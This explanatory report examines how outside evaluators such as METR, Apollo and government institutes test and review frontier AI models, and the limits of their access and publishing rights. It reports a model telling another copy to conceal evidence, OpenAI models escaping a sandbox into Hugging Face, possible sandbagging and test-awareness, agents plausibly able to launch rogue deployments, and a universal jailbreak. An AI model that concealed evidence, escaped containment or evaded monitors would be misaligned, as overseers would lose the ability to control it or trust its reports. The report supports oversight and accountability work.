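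### Government testing and the GPT-5.5 dispute

Government institutes test some of the same models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists biology and cybersecurity evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and cybersecurity evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute. The security company Irregular also tested the model's hacking abilities.

The British institute found GPT-5.5 was the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model publicly anyway, with safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. The institute therefore tested the safeguards too, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak,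 a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. In their tests, the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But the institute could not test the final version properly. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He also objected that companies are not obliged to listen to the institutes.

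The episode is partly a success for outside testing, because the institute found a serious flaw and OpenAI responded before the launch. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. But the institute's most important result concerned a version that OpenAI then changed, so it no longer described the product being released. The new safeguards needed their own test. Outside testers did attack them, but the public learned of the results from OpenAI.

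Hashim's complaint still applied in September, at least to some extent, when OpenAI launched Astra before the UK institute had finished testing it.

Google's staged release of Gemini 4 Argon would have left some time to act on a late finding from its outside testers. A staged release makes sense for any developer whose testers need longer, provided the first users can't do much damage with the model.

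### A capability test is not a review of the decision

Suppose an outside laboratory tests a version of Heron without its biology filter and reports that the model gives beginners useful help, which the developer already believed. The developer's decision to release Heron depends on how often the filter fails, how quickly staff can spot an attacker, and whether thieves could steal the weights. It also depends on alternatives, such as selling Heron only to vetted customers or waiting a month. The laboratory may have done excellent work without seeing any evidence on these points.

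A reassuring test result has similar limits. If Heron fails every biology task, the laboratory still has to consider whether its prompts were poor or the model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI partly accepts this point in its Preparedness Framework, which treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may find better ways to draw out its abilities after launch.

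When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught it, because this suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. But METR might become more worried if the next model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

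METR had also praised OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments", but OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face that summer. METR could only judge the monitoring from what OpenAI had shown it, and a test of one model was unlikely to reveal which other models lacked monitoring. One response is to place outside evaluators inside the company.

Testing before release can also come too late. METR's *Updates* page lists a January 2025 article arguing that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them. By the time a model is released, it may already have helped the company's staff write the code for its successor.

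OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders for something closer to a review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the company tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI ran the experiment itself because few outsiders have the necessary equipment and skills, then asked several outsiders, including METR, to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment on their advice and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

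The reviewers could challenge the company's reasoning, and the public could see how it responded, which is more than OpenAI's consultation clauses guarantee. But the reviewers assessed only one experiment, and a reviewer can approve an experiment's method without agreeing that the model should be released.

### Who controls the findings

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and usage credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR can afford to refuse payment because it has donors. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A small laboratory without such donors would find it harder to refuse a developer's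 money.

Limits on publication are a bigger constraint. The contract excerpts OpenAI released require testers to submit their publications for written approval, and they treat anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential. If Heron's developer used the same contract, a laboratory that broke the filter a week before launch couldn't warn the public without the developer's permission. Once Heron was on sale, findings about the public version would no longer be confidential for that reason. Findings from a special version without safeguards might stay confidential indefinitely, because the definition covers every version the company hasn't released.

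OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports this. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use the review to approve or reject METR's conclusions about risk, and METR did not change those conclusions or its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

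Under Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR could presumably have refused to sign a misleading version. Readers see only the agreed text, so they can't tell what either side conceded.

### The developers' case for keeping testing advisory

OpenAI says outside testers bring different methods and protect the company from confirming its own beliefs, but that their work is additional evidence to consider alongside internal assessments. There is a good argument for this, since a tester who has had ten days with a model and has barely seen its safeguards is poorly placed to decide whether to release it. If METR had held a veto over Opus 5.5, it would have based its decision on five tasks and whatever Anthropic had chosen to share.

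Developers also have reasons to control sensitive information. METR considers it "very reasonable" for them to check reports for accidental leaks. Attackers may also target testers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry that future attackers might.

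METR sees some value in keeping the arrangements informal for now. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it supported trying different forms of outside evaluation without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. Developers may share more with a tester who can't stop their launch. A formal system set up too early might also lock in tests that are no longer adequate for current models, as METR's tests appear to be for GPT-5.6 Sol.

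These arguments are stronger against a general veto than against a narrower rule. A developer could promise that if an outside tester breaks a safeguard, the model won't launch until the same tester has had a fair chance to attack the repaired version. The tester would only have to repeat a test it had already shown it could do, without weighing the model's benefits or judging the whole safety case. This rule might have delayed GPT-5.5's release somewhat, but it would have let the UK institute check whether OpenAI's fix worked. Hashim would probably want to go further, since he doesn't think developers should make the final decision.

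## METR's published reviews of developers' risk assessments

Besides testing models, METR reviews the arguments companies make about them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's written risk assessments. Each examines the company's evidence and reasoning and gives METR's own opinion of the risk. Anthropic's rules require an external review in some circumstances, but they don't appear to have required any of these five.

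### Anthropic's rules for external review

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who know how to test for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and how the results can be misleading. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The company consults its board about the choice and needs the Trust's approval.

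Anthropic gives reviewers the Risk Report with only the redactions it needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can split the report between reviewers as long as at least one of them sees each section. If Heron's developer did this, biologists could review the chapter on weapons and a security firm could review the chapter on theft of the weights. This makes good use of specialists, but nobody outside the company would have to judge whether the whole argument is sound.

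The company asks for comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report. They should address four topics:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and why
- how Anthropic could reduce the risks further

The reviewer also assesses whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether they hide anything relevant to a disagreement. Anthropic then asks for a public written report. Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. These terms are much better than OpenAI's contracts for testers, which require written approval before publication. But Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and commits to the full process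 in only two situations.

### When a review is mandatory

One situation is a request from the Trust. The other depends on two separate findings, one about the models and one about the redactions.

For the first finding, Anthropic has to conclude that a model covered by the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. To meet the acceleration test, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much to the research, and twice the rate it would otherwise expect. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

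Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, which the company would have to achieve in a single year.

The second finding applies only if the public version of the report omits so much important information that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

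| Does a model cross the threshold? (Anthropic decides) | Is the report significantly redacted? (The Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board or Trust can each find that it is) | Has the Trust asked for a review? | Is a review mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | Yes, though it can be private |

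Waiving the review makes some sense when a report has few redactions, because any outside expert can read and criticise it. Waiving it makes less sense when the report is heavily redacted and the model is just below the threshold. If Heron's developer judged that Heron fell slightly short of the threshold, it could redact most of its evidence, and no outsider would have to check the redacted material unless the Trust asked.

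Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the risk assessment, so they presumably decide this too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company.

Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only keep AI progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define. That explanation is reasonable, but the company can also change the condition that would require it to obtain a review.

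### The pilot and the review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for possible future obligations. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's released models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage (harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe). They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

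METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples from the company's alignment tests, and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. It then asked about the accuracy of the company's monitors, a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR couldn't publish the answers to the checklist.

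METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. Its main disagreement was about unwritten reasoning. A model may need to write out its thinking to carry out a complicated plot, but METR thought a model might notice a test, or favour a bad goal, without writing anything down. Anthropic's tests could miss this. METR considered it unlikely to be a serious problem in Opus 4, but the possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report's conclusion.

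METR also rejected some of the supporting arguments. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it would struggle with complex tasks, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little from hiding its abilities, because staff give weaker models fewer opportunities. METR replied that such a model might wait for a better opportunity or a more powerful successor.

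Anthropic made many changes in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. METR found the redactions small and justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about how Opus 4 compared with other models, and the company added a description of what it had shared.

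The report improved, but METR's published review is less useful as a record because it mostly discusses the improved version. Readers can learn from a footnote that METR once had six significant objections.

METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version it received on 11 February and another of a revised version from 3 March, and advised readers to use the first review. Readers could see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

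METR again saw an unredacted report and other private material, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it was more worried about the alignment tests. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was in a test. The tests had also failed to catch some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected that they had missed other problems. It found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

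METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It makes sense to use that evidence, but reviewers don't have it before a model is released. A reviewer who found the same weaknesses in the case for Heron two weeks before launch would have good reason to be less reassuring.

### The February 2026 report on automated research

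Automated research is dangerous even if the model is perfectly obedient, because it could speed up AI development so much that every other risk arrives sooner. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

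Much of the problem was Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the small sample, the wording and the limited choice of answers, and pointed out that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that can matter in a small survey.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of it. Suppose Heron can't replace any of its developer's researchers but lets each of them test ten ideas a week instead of two. If the company asks its staff whether Heron could do a colleague's whole job, they will truthfully answer no, and the company could miss how much its research has sped up.

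If METR had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about the risk, but it hadn't shown this when it published the report.

Anthropic planned some revisions. METR took them into account in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic's policy doesn't require executives to respond to a critical review or reconsider the decisions they based on the report. By May, the model had been on sale for months.

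METR also recommended better surveys and other indicators that would detect an acceleration in progress earlier. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's next report included such leading indicators. METR's advice may have contributed to their inclusion, though Anthropic had its own reasons to watch the pace of its research.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also reported signs that AI was accelerating research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Anthropic's report discussed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company didn't plan to release. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they depend more than usual on someone who has seen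 the private evidence.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised how much Anthropic had disclosed, assuming "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer who can read the private version can check at least part of that assumption. METR reviewed two sections of the report, but on very different terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The section divides its argument into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike the reviewers of the pilot, the METR team had no additional evidence to check these claims against, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

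Anthropic had the right to veto this October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to feedback but kept all its conclusions, so Anthropic seems to have used its power responsibly. But a company that can veto a review can also prevent the public from learning that the review was critical.

The veto also conflicts with the publication rules in Anthropic's policy, which restrict only confidential information. The October review was therefore presumably voluntary and outside the formal process. This makes the mandatory trigger more important, because reviewers have a right to criticise Anthropic in a public review under the formal process, whereas the terms of a voluntary review depend on what they and the company agree.

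METR had much better access for its November review, because it could draw on the internal data and interviews from its larger study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that this access lasted from 12 August to 29 October and included benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

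The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of research. In Brinsa's account, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

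Anthropic's public wording was defensible because its best estimate was below two, but a reader would reasonably have inferred a wider margin. METR could identify this problem because it had both versions.

### What METR could publish in November

Anthropic could redact non-public information from both the November review and the larger study. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. In the larger study, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

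This is better than a silent redaction because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but outsiders still can't check the evidence that persuaded METR that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help competitors speed up their own work. That is a stronger reason than protecting profits alone, because a detailed explanation of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also argues that outside evaluators are useful because they can examine evidence the company can't publish and then share their conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

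Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also thought Congress should subpoena the full evidence. This would let elected officials check METR's reasoning without revealing the evidence to competitors, provided the officials could keep it secret.

The evidence that METR could publish is quite uncertain. Brinsa explains that METR's main analysis used a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult METR assumed the tasks were. Most of the team thought a factor of about two was likely, but they also relied on evidence that METR could not publish. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase.

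In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it could still be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In Anthropic's example of an 81-fold gain, computing power still contributes a factor of 3, so better algorithms must contribute 27 instead of the usual 3. The company must therefore make three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

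Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working three times as fast would not triple algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If the supply of computing power grows only at its usual rate, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra treats these figures as very uncertain, but they show why a company can't infer its overall pace directly from a staff survey, which was one of METR's concerns in May.

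### Did the models cross the threshold for mandatory review?

The threshold METR called an "early warning" is probably the one that can trigger a mandatory review, but Anthropic's policy contains no threshold with that name. The policy has one threshold for automated research, and Anthropic writes there that adding earlier ones might be sensible. METR could therefore have meant some other marker that Anthropic used in its assessment.

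METR probably meant the part of the policy's threshold that covers the pace of progress. The dispute over the August report concerned a factor of two, the figure in the policy. The policy's change log also describes the ability to greatly advance AI development as a possible "early warning sign" of automated research in other fields.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was at least very close to the policy's threshold by autumn. Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed it, but she was giving her own opinion and hadn't seen the unredacted study. She also quotes Anthropic's filing for its public offering, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

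Even if METR meant the policy's threshold, its finding did not make a review mandatory, because the rule applies only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. METR can tell the public that a model has plausibly crossed it, but it can't decide that for the company. The Trust could avoid the dispute by requesting a review, which it can do whatever the executives think about the threshold.

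The uncertainty of the measurements gives executives a lot of discretion. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, two careful executives could disagree about whether progress had doubled. Under the policy, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling, but it only has to find it plausible that automation is responsible for much of it. So an outside reviewer who considers a doubling merely plausible hasn't shown that Anthropic misapplied its rule.

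A better rule would make external review mandatory if either the company or its most recent reviewer thinks a model may have crossed the threshold. This would add little burden, since the only immediate consequence would be another outside opinion. Dropping the redaction condition for models this capable would also make sense, because even an unredacted report can contain errors that its authors missed.

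Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. If the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold and redacts the report as heavily as it redacted METR's study, it will have to obtain an external review even if the Trust doesn't request one. The reviewer would then have the policy's broader right to publish.

### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. This made it possible to see whether the companies faced the same problems, which reviews of one company's document can't show. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

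Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and could then disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

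None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more editorial freedom than it had for the later October review of Anthropic's report.

Until it approved the use of its information, each company could withdraw without the public finding out. If one had left after seeing an alarming private report, the published assessment would have covered only the remaining companies, and readers might not have known that one was missing. All four stayed, so this didn't affect the result, but it could easily affect a future report if one company performed much worse than the rest.

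The companies could remove or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions because it needs good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

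### How independent is METR?

Donors fund METR, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but it does depend on them for access. A developer unhappy with a review could choose another reviewer or share less next time, and METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that this possibility affects METR's decisions.

METR also discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and firmly argues that METR is not a meaningful check. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail a comparable test.

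Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who live with its employees or have romantic relationships with them, but not friends, former colleagues or people who share an office building. It would be hard to exclude these groups without losing many of the people who understand the subject, but disclosing such ties in each review would help readers judge them.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR became a separate organisation in 2023, so this history doesn't give Christiano control over it, but the connection shows how small the field is.

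METR's reviews are some evidence that these ties haven't made it deferential to Anthropic. A reviewer who only wanted to please the company would not have written in May that the company's case was inadequate, or disclosed in November that it had removed most of the best evidence. The reviews also agree that the catastrophic risks they assessed were low or very low. METR may have been right about that, but no public case yet shows what it would do if it thought Anthropic should withdraw a model.

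Gyges's stronger point is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. New donations may help with staffing, but they can't give METR the right to delay a release or inspect a company that refuses.

Reviewers also face a scientific problem that more independence would not solve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that it is premature to talk about "verifying" safety because nobody has settled on how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standard, precise claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. METR can check whether Anthropic reported a survey correctly and whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but it can't confirm that the tests detected every dangerous tendency.

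### The seven questions for METR's reviews

| Question | Reviews of Anthropic's reports | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the reviewer? | Under the policy, Anthropic chooses after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval; it has no duty to use METR again | METR ran the exercise, but each company chose whether to take part and could withdraw |
| Who pays it, and what stake does it hold? | METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donors; some staff have social ties to AI companies | The same |
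| Who sets its scope? | Anthropic's report sets the subject, and each recent review covered only one section; METR chooses its methods | METR designed the assessment with the companies' needs in mind |
| What can it see? | From the private report alone in October 2026 to internal data and interviews in November | Internal models, their reasoning and private information from each company |
| When does it report? | For the February and August 2026 reports, more than two months after publication | About two months after the assessment period ended |
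| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing |
| What can it publish? | Terms vary from a company veto to redactions that METR can disclose; the policy promises broader rights for formal public reviews | METR controlled the report, but the companies could remove their non-public information |

The delay limits how much the reviews can affect the decisions they examine. In the November review, METR assessed models that Anthropic had been using in July. By November, the company had done several more months of AI-assisted research. If progress is now twice as fast as before, as much happens during a three-month review as used to happen in six months.

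## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A reviewer who works inside a company can start well before a report is finished. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic gave one organisation broad access, while OpenAI gave four organisations narrower assignments. Both companies kept some control over what the evaluators can publish.

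### How the programmes began

IT Brief New Zealand reported that several of OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in summer 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then got into Hugging Face's live systems. The models were still in development, so an outside evaluator who tested only finished models would have tested these only after the break-in.

Anthropic responded by checking its own tests. It halted all evaluations of hacking ability on the day it found records suggesting that its models might have reached the internet.

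Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from the attack that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which an outsider can't examine by prompting a model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo was already preparing to do this kind of work, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack is a good example of the problem it describes.

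By then, the heads of both companies had promised such access. In a September essay, Dario Amodei proposed it as the first of three steps towards developing AI more carefully. The other two were for governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had committed to the first step "voluntarily and unilaterally". Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

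Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes these as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That is much weaker than what the two chief executives had promised, because a company could meet it by hiring an accounting firm to read its documents for a few weeks. Amodei describes the Accord more generously, as having "advocated similar steps across the industry", but advocacy doesn't oblige any company to take those steps.

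### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use Anthropic's internal tools and have about as much access as the teams that assess its risks.

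Giving METR access similar to that of internal teams is a sensible standard, because those teams need enough information to judge the company's risks. If METR sees roughly what they see, it can notice when they have left something out. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. METR's access still isn't identical, since Anthropic could refuse individual requests during METR's autumn study of research speed, which overlapped with the new arrangement.

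The biggest change is in what METR can publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company could have vetoed the whole review. The reviewers explained that they had started before the new arrangement and expected different terms in future. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can now publish their conclusions without a company veto.

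Anthropic can still require redactions. EconoTimes reports that these must fall within predefined categories of sensitive information, but that Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one. A category covering ways to defeat a safeguard would be easy to justify, but Anthropic could stretch it to include an embarrassing description of how badly a safeguard had worked, and METR would not have the final say.

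Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's November study of research speed, from which it could remove "any non-public information". The study began in August, so an older agreement may have governed it. If the same right applies to METR's embedded work, the predefined categories do little to limit redaction, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

Redactions also make readers rely more on METR's judgement. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence in its study had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have weighed ambiguous evidence well, as well as to have reported the facts correctly. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't inspect. Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing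 their reasoning in detail, but they can't remove it while the company controls the evidence.

Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. SecureBio created the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI used in assessing GPT-5, and can presumably judge biological risks better than a general evaluator.

Accenture, a large consultancy, has a wider assignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. This is far more than METR has been raising from donors.

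### What OpenAI asked of its assessors

OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September, ten days after Altman's promise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, wrote them. OpenAI wanted assessors to have enough access to "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards.

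The principles begin with the safety claims that an assessor assesses. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the conditions it covers and the assumptions behind it. A safety case combines such claims and must also state the remaining risk. If Heron's developer claimed only that "Heron is well monitored", an assessor would struggle to disprove it. A claim that automated monitors had read every internal conversation since 1 June would be much easier to check.

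The first area OpenAI wants assessed is the safety cases, from training to public release. Assessors would consider whether the evidence holds up, which is a question of adequacy, and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, which is a question of compliance. OpenAI is therefore asking for both kinds of review that Homewood and colleagues distinguish. The second area is the safeguards against misuse.

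OpenAI expects several assessors to review different parts of the case according to their expertise, and Anthropic has the option of splitting a Risk Report between reviewers. Under either arrangement, there may be nobody outside the company who judges the whole case.

The principles also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company has broken its own rules, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. A long delay would also matter more than it used to, because the model might be obsolete by the time the public read about the problem.

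### The four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally, a period that tests of finished models don't cover.

Apollo has the broadest set of questions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

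- Training did not reward this behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

These claims could form much of a safety case, so Apollo's work is closer to external review than to ordinary external testing. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data, test results and records of changes to the training. Apollo's staff can also see monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged, and talk to relevant researchers. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims.

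METR intends to carry out two assessments. The first concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, but it can't switch to another run that looks more worrying. The second would cover monitoring, and the two organisations have only a preliminary agreement about it.

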